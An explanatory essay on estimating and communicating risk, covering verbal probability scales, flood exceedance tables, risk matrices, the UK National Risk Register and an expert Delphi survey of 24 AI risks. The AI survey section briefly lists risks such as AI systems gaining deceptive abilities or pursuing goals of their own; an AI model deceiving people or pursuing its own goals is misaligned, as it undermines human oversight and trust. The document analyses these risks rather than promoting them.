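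Official scales define "likely" differently. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists it as 66–90% at the European Food Safety Authority, 66–100% at the IPCC and 60–90% at NATO. British intelligence analysts also use "likely" for a 58% chance, which is below all three ranges. Ebert and colleagues found that people put significantly different numbers on "likely" when they answered with a frequency instead of a percentage chance. Mastrandrea and colleagues add that readers may interpret such words differently depending on how serious the consequences seem.

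Publishing a scale helps little if it is in an appendix. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people sentences from American intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers meant. On average, the answers overlapped with the official American ranges by 32% for people who saw only the words and by 66% for those who saw the range in brackets beside them. A link to the full table, or a box that appeared when the reader pointed at the word, made no substantial difference. A range in brackets also avoids false precision, since "likely (55–75%)" is no more exact than the analyst intends.

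### Likelihood and confidence

The probability of an event is separate from the quality of the evidence for that estimate, and the IPCC has a scale for each. Likelihood runs from "exceptionally unlikely" (0–1%) to "virtually certain" (99–100%). Confidence has five levels, from "very low" to "very high", and depends on how good and consistent the evidence is and how much experts agree. Mastrandrea and colleagues forbid IPCC authors from treating confidence as a probability or using "about as likely as not" to mean that nobody knows. The IPCC's 2021 report still used five levels of confidence, according to the R Street Institute's *Communicating Scientific Uncertainty is Vital to Improve Climate Literacy* (2021).

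Suppose the council's register gives a 10% chance both to the payment stoppage and to a new fraud in which a caller imitates the treasurer's voice. The first figure comes from 42 stoppages in 400 council-years, while the second is one consultant's guess. A month of research could move the second figure to 2% or 30% but would barely change the first, so the council might pay for the research before it pays for any protection. Some people doubt that confidence adds anything to a probability, because a single bet on either risk would be worth the same, but the council has more choices than betting. British intelligence analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low partly to show how easily a judgement could change.

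Likelihood and confidence are easy to confuse when a writer gives only one. "We have low confidence that the levee would fail" sounds reassuring, although the engineer may only mean that nobody has inspected it. Under the IPCC's rules, authors mostly give either a likelihood or a level of confidence, and normally state a likelihood only when their confidence is high. A reader who doesn't know these rules could take "low confidence" to mean "improbable".

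Sometimes an analyst can also quantify the uncertainty in a likelihood estimate. For the Big Piney River in Missouri, USGS is 90% sure that the flood with a 1% yearly chance would reach between 20.6 and 22.85 feet. If a town there built a levee to 21 feet, the yearly chance that water would come over it might be a little under 1% or well above it, and the river's records are not enough to tell which.

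## Estimating impact

The river town's engineer can estimate how likely the water is to come over the levee without knowing what it would do to the streets behind. Before she can estimate the damage, someone has to decide what counts as damage, whose damage to include and when to stop counting.

### Which harms, to whom and for how long

Suppose a flood fills the old quarter to knee height. Repairing the school and the other council buildings costs £3 million, which is the figure the council's insurer needs. Repairing the shops and houses as well brings the total to £12 million. If the shops stay shut for two months, their owners and staff lose another £3 million. The council would count all of that lost trade, but a national ministry would count less, because some customers will drive to the next town and spend their money there.

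These figures don't count residents who drown or children who miss a term of school. An analyst can report such harms on separate lines, as Kaplan and Garrick's definition allows, or convert everything into money, which means putting a price on a death. A single total is easier to compare with the cost of a higher levee, but readers who disagree with a price can't adjust the total unless the analyst also reports its parts. Nor can they tell from a total who bears the losses, which matters because one household may recover £20,000 from its insurer while another loses all its savings.

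Estimates of both financial losses and deaths depend on how long the losses or deaths are counted. The death count for Hurricane Maria roughly tripled between the first month after the storm and the sixth. A survey a week after the flood would record wet carpets and broken boilers, while one a year later would also record mould and shops that had reopened and then failed.

The analyst must also choose which flood to describe. A typical flood wets some cellars and ground floors near the bank, and a shopkeeper deciding how much money to keep in reserve needs to know what that costs. People planning an evacuation care more about the worst case. But the analyst can always make the worst case worse by adding a broken siren, a full school or a second storm, and each addition makes it less probable. "The worst flood we would expect in 500 years" is a usable description, unlike "the worst possible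 flood", because it comes with a likelihood.

### An exceedance table for the town

The alternative to picking one flood is to describe all of them. The engineer takes a range of water levels, works out which buildings would get wet and how deeply, and prices the repairs. She does the same for a breach of the levee and for a cloudburst, and matches each result with its yearly chance. Her (invented) results look like this:

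| Total flood damage in one year | Chance of more than this |
|---|---|
| £1 million | 10% |
| £10 million | 2% |
| £100 million | 0.2% |

Each percentage is an exceedance probability, the chance that a loss is larger than a stated amount within a stated period. The rows overlap, because a year with £150 million of damage is above all three amounts, so nobody should add them up. To find the chance that the damage falls between two amounts, subtract one row from the row above it:

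| Damage in the year | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| £1 million or less, including none | 100% − 10% | 90% |
| £1 million to £10 million | 10% − 2% | 8% |
| £10 million to £100 million | 2% − 0.2% | 1.8% |
| More than £100 million | | 0.2% |

These bands don't overlap, and they add up to 100%. They also show what a typical damaging flood is like. Of the years with more than £1 million of damage, four in five have less than £10 million, and only one in fifty has more than £100 million.

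If the engineer plots the exceedance probabilities with damage on the horizontal axis and probability on the vertical axis, she gets the falling risk curve that Kaplan and Garrick describe. Engineers usually scale both axes so that each step is ten times the last, because otherwise the rare, expensive years would be squeezed into a corner. If she joins her last two points with a straight line on a chart scaled this way, the chance of more than £50 million in damage is 0.4%.

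A resident can use the curve to look up the chance of exceeding a given amount of damage, and a treasurer may use it to find the amount for a given chance. For example, the council needs access to £10 million to cover the damage in all but the worst 2% of years. The curve's steepness also matters. If the chance in the last row were 1% instead of 0.2%, half of the years with more than £10 million of damage would exceed £100 million, instead of a tenth, and the council would need a different plan even though the first two rows had not changed. The table doesn't show whether the worst years cost £110 million or £600 million, because it stops at £100 million.

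So a flood in this town has no single impact, and for the same reason it has no single likelihood. The newspaper could report a yearly chance of one in ten, the engineer one in fifty and the emergency planner one in five hundred, and all three would be right about floods of different sizes. (The 2% for damage above £10 million happens to equal the yearly chance of water over the levee, but these are different events. Some floods over the levee will be shallow and cheap, and some breaches will be expensive while the river is still below the top.)

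Most types of event, including fires, frauds, epidemics and software failures, range in impact from trivial to ruinous, and the trivial ones are usually far more common.

### Five levels of harm for 24 AI risks

The flood table works because the damage is in pounds. When harms include lost privacy and rigged elections, analysts often use a severity scale, which sorts different harms into a few levels. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used such a scale to collect judgements from 272 specialists in 37 countries. The judgements covered the 24 subdomains of the AI Risk Repository, the catalogue that Slattery and colleagues compiled.

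The study followed the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. To qualify, they needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications. Each person estimated the severity only of risks they said they knew about, and the number claiming expertise ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

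MIT FutureTech, the research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that led the study with the University of Queensland, has published the wording of the question. It asked "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" from a named risk between 2025 and 2030. Participants spread 100 points over five levels. They had to assume "business as usual", meaning that companies and governments keep up their existing practices but add no new safeguards specific to AI. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, including these three:

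| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most |
| Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
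| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

If a risk could do several kinds of harm, participants used the highest level that any of those harms reached. A risk that kills nobody but costs $200 billion therefore counts as catastrophic.

Each answer is a rough version of the town's table of bands. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives the example of a risk with 20% on negligible, 30% on minor, 30% on substantial, 15% on severe and 5% on catastrophic. Adding from the top gives exceedance probabilities: 5% for catastrophic harm, 20% for severe harm or worse, and 50% for substantial harm or worse. The researchers also number the levels from 1 to 5 and calculate a mean severity:

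$$0.20 \times 1 + 0.30 \times 2 + 0.30 \times 3 + 0.15 \times 4 + 0.05 \times 5 = 2.55$$

Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within the five years. These five had the highest mean severity:

| Risk | Mean severity (out of 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
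| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

"Dangerous capabilities" is the risk that AI systems acquire abilities, such as weapons design or deception, that could cause mass harm. "Competitive dynamics" is the risk that companies or states race each other and release unsafe systems. The two risks have the same mean severity, but the panel thought the first was about five percentage points more likely to cause a catastrophe.

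A mean severity hides the spread, just as an expected loss does. Take two invented risks:

| | Negligible | Minor | Substantial | Severe | Catastrophic | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 5% | 15% | 30% | 25% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Risk B | 0% | 10% | 40% | 40% | 10% | 3.5 |

Risk A is more likely than B to cause little harm and also more likely to end in catastrophe. Their mean severities are equal, but someone whose job is to prevent catastrophes would rank A well above B. In the panel's results, the gap between dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics is less certain, because the confidence intervals overlap and partly different groups of experts rated the two risks. The gap between false information and dangerous capabilities is larger, at almost nine points, although their mean severities differ by only 0.05.

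Another weakness of the mean is that numbering the levels from 1 to 5 makes the step from severe to catastrophic the same size as the step from negligible to minor. Moving from negligible to minor can mean losing $11,000 instead of $9,000.

The panel also estimated the chance of catastrophe if governments and companies make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks. The estimate fell to 12% for dangerous capabilities and 7% for competitive dynamics. Only five of the 24 risks stayed above 10%, but none dropped below 5%. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of this scenario short, and they accept that experts may have imagined different policies.

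### How far to trust the panel's numbers

The 21.5% is an average of the points that experts placed on "catastrophic", though it is easily mistaken for a share of the experts. MIT's *Delphi findings*, the project's own guide to its charts, makes this mistake when it describes the bars as the percentage "who chose Catastrophic". The average could be 21.5% if every expert gave about that figure, or if about a fifth were certain of catastrophe and the rest ruled it out. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed sharply about how many points to give the top level.

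They also stress that the averages summarise expert beliefs, not measured frequencies. Experts can start from past losses for some of the risks, such as cybercrime, but there is no base rate for others, such as AI systems pursuing goals of their own. The 10% line is only a reference point, and a small change in the wording of the levels could move some risks across it.

The participants were specialists in AI risk, with no tested record as forecasters. Saeri and colleagues reasonably chose them because generalists would struggle to tell 24 technical risks apart. But earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than good forecasters do. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also be more worried than their colleagues, and each participant was rating risks they had chosen to study. All of this would push the figures up, though nobody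 yet knows by how much.

In a trial with six experts, the "catastrophic" level of financial loss began at $10 billion. The researchers raised this to $100 billion, partly because cybercrime already costs more than $10 billion a year, but they did not raise the upper limit of "severe" to match. This left no level for a loss of $50 billion, and one participant asked where to put it.

The thresholds also equate different kinds of harm inconsistently. "Severe" begins at about 100 casualties or $100 million, which is $1 million per casualty. "Catastrophic" begins at 1 million deaths or $100 billion, which is $100,000 per death. Few people would defend either rate, let alone both. Saeri and colleagues raise a similar doubt about political harm, suggesting that a permanent authoritarian regime may be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. If some experts had deaths in mind and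 others money, they were using the same word to estimate the chances of very different things.

Participants also disagreed about what to count as a loss. One calculated that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year were out of work for a year, the loss would be $100 billion and therefore catastrophic, even if society were flourishing. Another asked what the comparison should be, using formulas that estimate kidney function as an example. Some of these formulas overestimate it in certain groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants, and some die waiting. Such a formula looks harmful compared with a perfect test, but if the realistic alternative is an expensive blood test that those patients' insurance won't cover, it is much less clear how many deaths to blame on the formula.

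The largest ambiguity may be whether impact means the harm from one disaster or the total harm over a period. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) described a catastrophic outcome as "an event" with more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Participants were actually asked about the harm from each risk over five years, which could build up from millions of small frauds. One participant wrote that AI-assisted scams already exceed a catastrophic threshold of $20 billion a year, which is $100 billion spread over five years. On that reading, the catastrophe is already under way, and a participant should give that outcome nearly all the points. Someone picturing a single enormous fraud would give it very few, and the published average mixes both readings.

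The scale had no column for harm to animals or to AI systems that might be able to suffer, although "AI welfare" was one of the 24 risks. The researchers told participants to adapt the column on human rights, and many found that difficult. One participant was more than 99.999% sure that the risk would come to nothing, but thought that if it didn't, the suffering could be many orders of magnitude worse than that of all factory farming. The participant couldn't express this view on a scale whose five levels stop at "catastrophic". Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of their main charts and warn against reading its low ratings as a judgement that it is unimportant.

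Finally, the 24 chances can't be added together to get an overall chance. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the university's press release, explains that the categories overlap and the scenarios may affect one another. Adding 18 risks of at least 10% each gives an impossible total of at least 180%. Treating 18 risks of exactly 10% as independent gives an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe, but that is right only if the risks have no common causes. If they nearly always occurred together, the overall chance might be little more than that of the most likely one. Participants in the study weren't asked for an overall chance, and it can't be calculated from their answers.

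### How the threshold changes the likelihood

A chance of around 20% looks implausibly high beside the results of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The participants were experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on short-range questions. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that the median superforecaster gave a 0.01% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 and the median AI expert 0.35%. The Delphi panel's 21.5% is about sixty times the AI experts' figure.

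The word "catastrophe" accounts for much of this. In the tournament it meant the death of more than 10% of all people within five years, or about 800 million. The Delphi panel's threshold was 1 million deaths, and it could also be reached with no deaths at all. Saeri and colleagues give the difference in thresholds as a reason why the two sets of figures are hard to compare, but there are others:

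| | Delphi panel | Forecasting tournament |
|---|---|---|
| When people answered | September–November 2025 | June–October 2022 |
| Who answered | Specialists in AI risk | Superforecasters and experts |
| Harms that count | Ten kinds, including money, rights and privacy | Deaths only |
| Cause | One AI risk at a time | AI as a whole |
| Figure reported | Mean | Median |

Reporting the mean instead of the median tends to raise the panel's figures. If nine people answer 1% and a tenth person answers 91%, the mean is 10% and the median is 1%. The tournament also offered money for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments, which may have discouraged careless answers. But it asked about AI as a whole and covered about eight years instead of five, which should both have raised its figures.

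Asking the same people about two thresholds is a cleaner test. The tournament's forecasters also estimated the probability of human extinction, defined as a population below 5,000. For 2030, switching to this threshold lowered the superforecasters' median from 0.01% to 0.0001% and the AI experts' from 0.35% to 0.02%.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a newer comparison from a survey in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, and superforecasters gave 70%. The median expert gave a 1% chance that more than 10% of humanity would die because of AI by 2050 if AI progressed slowly up to 2030, and 5% if it progressed rapidly. Raising the threshold changed the same panel's answer for the same year from "probably" to "probably not".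 The comparison isn't perfect, because the second question also specified the speed of progress and didn't count financial damage.

In the survey, the experts' median probability that more than 10% of humanity would die by 2030 was 0.08% with slow progress and 1% with rapid progress. The tournament's 0.35% from 2022 falls within that range, so the age of its forecasts probably explains little of the gap with the Delphi panel.

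Who makes the estimate can matter as much as the threshold. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 participants discussed the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group, all specialists, put it at 20%, and the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The organisers had picked people who disagreed, so the gap is wider than in an ordinary panel, but the threshold can't explain it because both groups used the same one.

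The format in which people answer can also change their estimates. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, a reader pointed out that members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", than in percentages. An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, though he expected it to be weaker among experts and superforecasters. People asked to divide 100 points among five boxes might similarly put a few points in every box, and a few points on "catastrophic" is already a high probability.

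A forecasting question can at least set the threshold and period in advance. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. On the Delphi panel's scale, an epidemic that killed 200,000 people would be only "severe" by death toll, but "catastrophic" if it cost $100 billion.

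## Combining likelihood and impact, and how each is mistaken for the other

The river town's engineer has estimated the yearly chance of each range of flood damage. To judge whether a stronger levee is worth the money, the council has to combine those chances with the amounts of damage.

### The expected loss from floods

The usual first step is to work out the expected loss. The engineer picks a typical loss for each band and multiplies it by the band's chance:

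| Damage in the year | Chance | Typical loss | Chance × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1 million to £10 million | 8% | £3 million | £0.24 million |
| £10 million to £100 million | 1.8% | £30 million | £0.54 million |
| More than £100 million | 0.2% | £300 million | £0.60 million |
| Total | 10% | | £1.38 million |

Years with £1 million of damage or less count as zero here. If they averaged £20,000, they would add only £18,000 to the total.

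A repair that prevented every flood in the middle band would save £0.54 million a year on average, so it would be worth the council taking out a loan for it at £0.3 million a year. The £1.38 million is also an average, so it can't be used as a forecast for any one year.

The rarest band contributes the most to the expected loss, 43%, and the engineer knows the least about it. Her exceedance table stops at £100 million, so the £300 million figure for this band is a guess. If she had guessed £600 million, the expected loss would be £1.98 million, and if she had guessed £150 million, it would be £1.08 million. The small floods, for which she has the best records, contribute only 17% of the expected loss.

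### The same average from two different risks

Suppose the council also faces a 50% chance each year of losing £1 million and a 0.05% chance of losing £1 billion. Their expected losses are equal:

$$0.5 \times £1\text{ million} = 0.0005 \times £1{,}000\text{ million} = £0.5\text{ million a year}$$

The treasurer can treat the first risk as an irregular bill. It is almost certain to arrive at least once in ten years, and putting aside £0.5 million a year will roughly cover it. The second has a 0.5% chance of happening in ten years, and the council would need 2,000 years to save for it at £0.5 million a year. The council has to buy insurance, get a promise of help from the national government or find a way to make the disaster less damaging.

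The council will also be able to check its estimate of the first risk much sooner than its estimate of the second. Ten years of accounts would reveal a serious error about the first, but a century without the second would be unsurprising whether its yearly chance was 0.05% or 0.5%.

### Multiplying grades in a risk matrix

Many organisations don't have figures like the engineer's and instead use a risk matrix, a grid with grades of likelihood along one side and grades of impact along the other. Each cell has a colour or a priority, such as "high", and staff place each risk in a cell. Some organisations number the grades from 1 to 5 and multiply a risk's two grades to get its score.

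The score goes wrong when each grade stands for ten times as much as the one below. Suppose likelihood runs from 0.001% at grade 1 to 10% at grade 5, and impact from £10,000 to £100 million:

| Likelihood grade | Impact grade | Meaning | Expected loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 10% chance of £10,000 | £1,000 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 1% chance of £100,000 | £1,000 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.1% chance of £1 million | £1,000 | 9 |
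| 1 | 5 | 0.001% chance of £100 million | £1,000 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.01% chance of £1 million | £100 | 6 |

The first four risks have the same expected loss, but those in the middle of the grid get higher scores. The last risk has a tenth of the expected loss of the £100 million disaster above it but still gets a higher score.

In *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, Krisper (2021) explains that the fault arises because grades only put things in order, like places in a race, so multiplying them makes no more sense than multiplying the words "high" and "moderate". He objects to adding grades for the same reason, which seems too strict for a scale like the one above. If every step multiplies the quantity by ten, adding the grades ranks risks in the same order as multiplying the quantities, and the first four risks all get 6 while the last gets 5. Adding fails when the steps are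 uneven or when nobody has said how big they are.

A lot of money can depend on one rank. Krisper describes ISO 26262, the international safety standard for car electronics, which adds up ranks for severity, exposure and controllability to decide how strict the development process must be. Dropping from the strictest level to the next can halve the development effort. But one exposure rank covers situations that occur "a few times a year" for most drivers, and the next covers those that occur "once a month or more often" for an average driver, so it isn't clear which rank applies to something that happens eight times a year.

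### Cox's criticisms, and a test of the worst one

The best-known attack on the method is Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, which covers matrices that only use colours or words as well as those with scores. Cox makes four criticisms:

1. Matrices have poor resolution. A typical one can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, sometimes less than 10%, because very different risks share a cell.
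2. They can rank a smaller risk above a larger one.
3. They are a poor guide to spending, because the categories alone can't show where money would reduce risk the most.
4. The inputs are ambiguous. When consequences are uncertain, nobody can grade severity objectively, and two people may give the same risk opposite ratings.

Krisper retells an example of the second problem, which Cox and his colleagues built on an American military standard. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Both leaks get the top grade for frequency. The ounce counts as negligible, which makes the first leak a "medium" risk, while the ten pounds count as at least marginal, which makes the second "high". But the first machine loses 52.5 pounds a week. The matrix goes wrong because its top frequency grade has no upper limit, so an event that happens 840 times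 a week looks no more frequent than one that happens once. (A defender could reply that ten pounds of fuel in one go may do more harm than a steady drip. That would justify the ranking, but someone would have to show it.)

Cox's most serious criticism of risk matrices is that they can do worse than chance. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, use a grid of four cells to explain how this can happen. A risk is rated high if its frequency and severity are both high, low if both are low, and medium if only one is high.

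Suppose frequency and severity are each scored from 0 to 1, with the boundary at 0.5, and worse events are rarer, so that the two scores always add up to 0.75. A risk with a frequency of 0.40 and a severity of 0.35 is rated "low", and its product is 0.14. A risk with a frequency of 0.70 and a severity of 0.05 is rated "medium", but its product is only 0.035. Under these assumptions, every medium risk has a smaller product than every low one, so picking at random between a medium and a low risk would find the larger one more often than following the ratings.

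Vatanpour and her co-authors point out that frequency and severity often move in opposite directions, because organisations work hardest to prevent the worst accidents. So they tested a matrix on twelve infections that people in Canada might catch from donated blood. Severity and frequency had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), as Cox's argument requires, but the matrix still put the medium risks above the low ones. They produced a reversal only by adding four invented infections, generated from a curve fitted to the real data. The test gave more support to Cox's complaint about resolution, since the "low" category contained risks that differed by a factor of 1,000.

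The test compares the matrix with a ranking that depends partly on the authors' judgment. They took the frequencies from health data but chose the severity values themselves, from 10 for the mildest infections to 100,000 for the worst. With those values, the mild TT virus is thirty times as great a risk as HIV because it is so common in donors. Someone who thought an HIV infection was more than 10,000 times as bad as a mild one would need a different ranking to judge the matrix against.

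### Better matrices

Vatanpour and colleagues conclude that people should keep using matrices to inform decisions, but not to make them. According to the ISO standard they quote, a matrix is attractive mainly because it is fairly easy to use and sorts risks quickly, but ratings vary a lot between raters, and low risks can't be added up into a medium one. A matrix can also get people from different departments to discuss the same list, which is useful even if the colours are rough.

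Some of the faults can be fixed. Levine (2012), in *Improving risk matrices*, recommends grades that rise by multiples, because they separate risks of very different sizes better than equal steps do. Other faults come from giving each risk only one point on the grid, although a risk such as "flooding" covers events with different likelihoods and impacts.

Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, deal with this by asking for the likelihood of several levels of severity. In their example, a warning service for heavy rain in Sydney, the forecaster estimates the chances of more than 100 mm, 150 mm and 200 mm of rain in a day. Each chance falls into a likelihood band, which gives one cell in each column of the matrix, and the service issues the highest warning among those cells.

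The words "more than" are essential. Taggart and Wilke compare two forecasts on a matrix with separate categories, in which a yellow warning requires a 10% chance:

| | Moderate | Severe | Extreme | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast A | 9% | 9% | 9% | None |
| Forecast B | 11% | 0% | 0% | Yellow |

Forecast A is the more threatening, with a 27% chance of at least moderate rain and a 9% chance of extreme rain. It gets no warning because its probability is split among three categories, each below 10%. If the forecaster instead gives the chance of each level *or worse*, the figures for A become 27%, 18% and 9%, and A gets a warning. These are exceedance probabilities, so a matrix that uses them is a coarse version of the engineer's table.

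### The matrix in Britain's risk register

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (July 2026), the latest edition of its public list of possible emergencies, covers 95 risks and scenarios. Its companion, *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), shows a matrix with five grades of impact, from minor to catastrophic, and five bands of likelihood: under 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and over 25%. Impact covers seven kinds of harm, including deaths, economic damage and the loss of essential services.

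Each entry describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the event after the assessors exclude highly unlikely extremes. For a pandemic caused by an unknown germ, they assume that up to half the population falls ill. They rate this scenario as catastrophic, with a 5–25% chance of happening within five years. The Cabinet Office explained for the 2023 edition that the likelihood is the chance of the worst-case scenario. Readers who take it as the chance of any pandemic will probably think pandemics are rarer than the assessors do, and those who treat the scenario as a prediction will expect a pandemic to be more severe than they should.

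The guide labels the 5–25% band "High", while British intelligence analysts use "highly unlikely" for 10–20%. These labels are compatible because, according to the Cabinet Office, every risk in the underlying assessment is relatively unlikely, and "high" means high for a national emergency. But someone who sees "catastrophic impact, high likelihood" without the percentages could easily conclude that the government expects a catastrophe.

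Each likelihood band is roughly five times as high as the last, but the numbers 1 to 5 don't show this. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a better design would help, in two online experiments with 2,699 people. In the first, 1,426 British adults saw two flood risks in one of four formats: a standard matrix based on the register, a matrix with square cells, a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the top grades, or a short paragraph. They then answered eight basic questions and 18 harder ones, such as which of two flood-prevention schemes had reduced the likelihood more. The second experiment also tested relabelling the grades as 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625.

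The matrices did not always work better than the paragraph. The new labels improved understanding, and there was weaker evidence that the growing cells did. None of the designs changed people's preference for reducing a flood's impact by one grade over reducing its likelihood by one. That preference may be reasonable, since a person can have good reason to care more about how bad a flood is than about how often it comes. Two people can therefore read the same matrix correctly and still rank the risks differently.

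### AI risk levels without a probability

Some scales that appear to measure risk leave out likelihood. Ziosi and colleagues contrast the limits used in older industries with those that AI companies set for their most advanced systems. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than 1 in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Most leading AI developers instead use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. Some developers describe in general terms the harm that could follow from reaching a threshold, but they mostly don't say how probable that harm is.

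A company might assign a system to its top level because the system can help an amateur build a weapon. The level describes a hazard, much like IARC's cancer groups. The probability of an attack also depends on how many people want to carry one out, whether they can get the materials and how well the safeguards work. Two systems at the same level could therefore carry very different risks, and a system could move up a level even as the company reduced the chance of harm by restricting access to it.

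Capability thresholds are practical because a company can test an ability before it releases a system, whereas some of the harms have no past cases from which to estimate a probability. With a threshold, staff also know in advance when they have to act. Thresholds cause confusion when readers mistake the name of a level for an estimate of likelihood. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI accepts several formats that would avoid this, including a matrix with a range of percentages and a range of damage in euros. It also accepts a format with only the words "unlikely" and "high", which leaves readers to supply their own numbers.

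### Hearing a higher probability when the outcome is worse

When readers put their own number on a word such as "possible", the severity of the event can affect the number they choose. In 1990 the psychologists Weber and Hilton asked people what probabilities they understood by such words in statements about illnesses. The answers depended partly on how common people thought the illness was and partly on how serious it was. These two influences are hard to separate because serious illnesses are usually rarer than mild ones. A reader who raises the number because a disease is serious may also lower it because the disease is rare, which hides the increase.

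In three studies reported in *Communicating Environmental Risks* (2011), Harris and Corner varied how bad an event would be without changing how common it seemed. People took the same phrase to mean a higher probability when the outcome was severe. So if the river town's leaflet gives both wet cellars and a collapsed levee "a small chance", residents may think the collapse is more likely, although the engineer meant the same probability for both. Adding a percentage beside the words makes this misreading less likely.

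Percentages may not remove the effect altogether. In an earlier experiment (2009), Harris, Corner and Hahn showed people a picture that represented the probability of an event exactly. Participants still gave a higher estimate when the event was very bad than when it was fairly neutral, but only if somebody could control the event.

### Strong feelings and neglected probabilities

A different mistake is to focus so much on the outcome that its probability hardly counts. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein named this "probability neglect" in a 2002 article, where he argued that vivid dangers lead the public to demand, and governments to provide, protection against extremely unlikely harms.

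He drew on *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, which Rottenstreich and Hsee had published the year before. They asked students how much they would pay to avoid either a painful but harmless electric shock or the loss of $20, at two levels of probability. The median answers were:

| | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

The price rose almost in step with the probability for the money, but a chance 99 times as high raised the price for the shock by less than half. In a companion study, 40 students chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. Most preferred the money when either prize was certain, but most preferred the kiss when the chance of winning either was 1%. Rottenstreich and Hsee concluded that people are less sensitive to probability when an outcome stirs their feelings.

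The kiss study did not replicate. Many Labs 2, a project that repeated 28 psychology findings with volunteers in many countries, reported in 2018 that the reversal did not appear with thousands of participants instead of 40. There was a small difference, but in the opposite direction. The project did not repeat the shock study, so the evidence for that result still comes from a small sample and imaginary choices.

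The result of the shock study may have another explanation. McGraw, Shafir and Todorov argued in 2010 that people can easily take 1% of $20, but have no number for a shock that they could multiply by 1%. If so, feelings are not needed to explain the result, and people should be just as insensitive to the probability of losing a dull object with no price attached. Under either explanation, people may give probability too little weight when they judge a danger that isn't measured in money, but it is much less certain that fear is the reason.

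### Liking, dread and the affect heuristic

Feelings can also shift judgements of likelihood and impact together. Psychologists use the term "affect heuristic" for judging the risks and benefits of something by one's overall feeling about it. In the best-known study, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues reported in 2000 that telling people about the large benefits of a technology such as nuclear power led them to judge its risks as lower, though they had learned nothing new about the risks. A replication led by Emir Efendić found the same pattern in 2022. If a resident who dislikes the council's new levee design rates it as both more likely to fail and more harmful if it does, both ratings may reflect her dislike of the design rather than separate judgements of likelihood and impact.

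People may still be able to tell likelihood and impact apart. Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann, in *How Do People Judge Risks*, recall a 1979 finding that members of the public estimated that nuclear power caused the fewest deaths of any hazard on a list, yet rated its risk the highest. They evidently did not believe that nuclear accidents were killing many people, but they seem to have understood "risk" to include how terrible an accident could be, which is one of the word's ordinary meanings.

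Pachur and his co-authors tested how much feelings affect answers to different questions. In their first study, 33 students in Basel judged 24 types of cancer, and a second study used a wider mix of causes of death. Participants were asked which of two causes kills more people, how much public money should be spent to save one person from each cause, and, in the second study, which cause carried the higher risk of death. The influence of dread, relative to that of examples people remembered, was smaller on the question about numbers of deaths than on the other two. This suggests that the best way to find out how many people something kills is to ask "how many people a year?"

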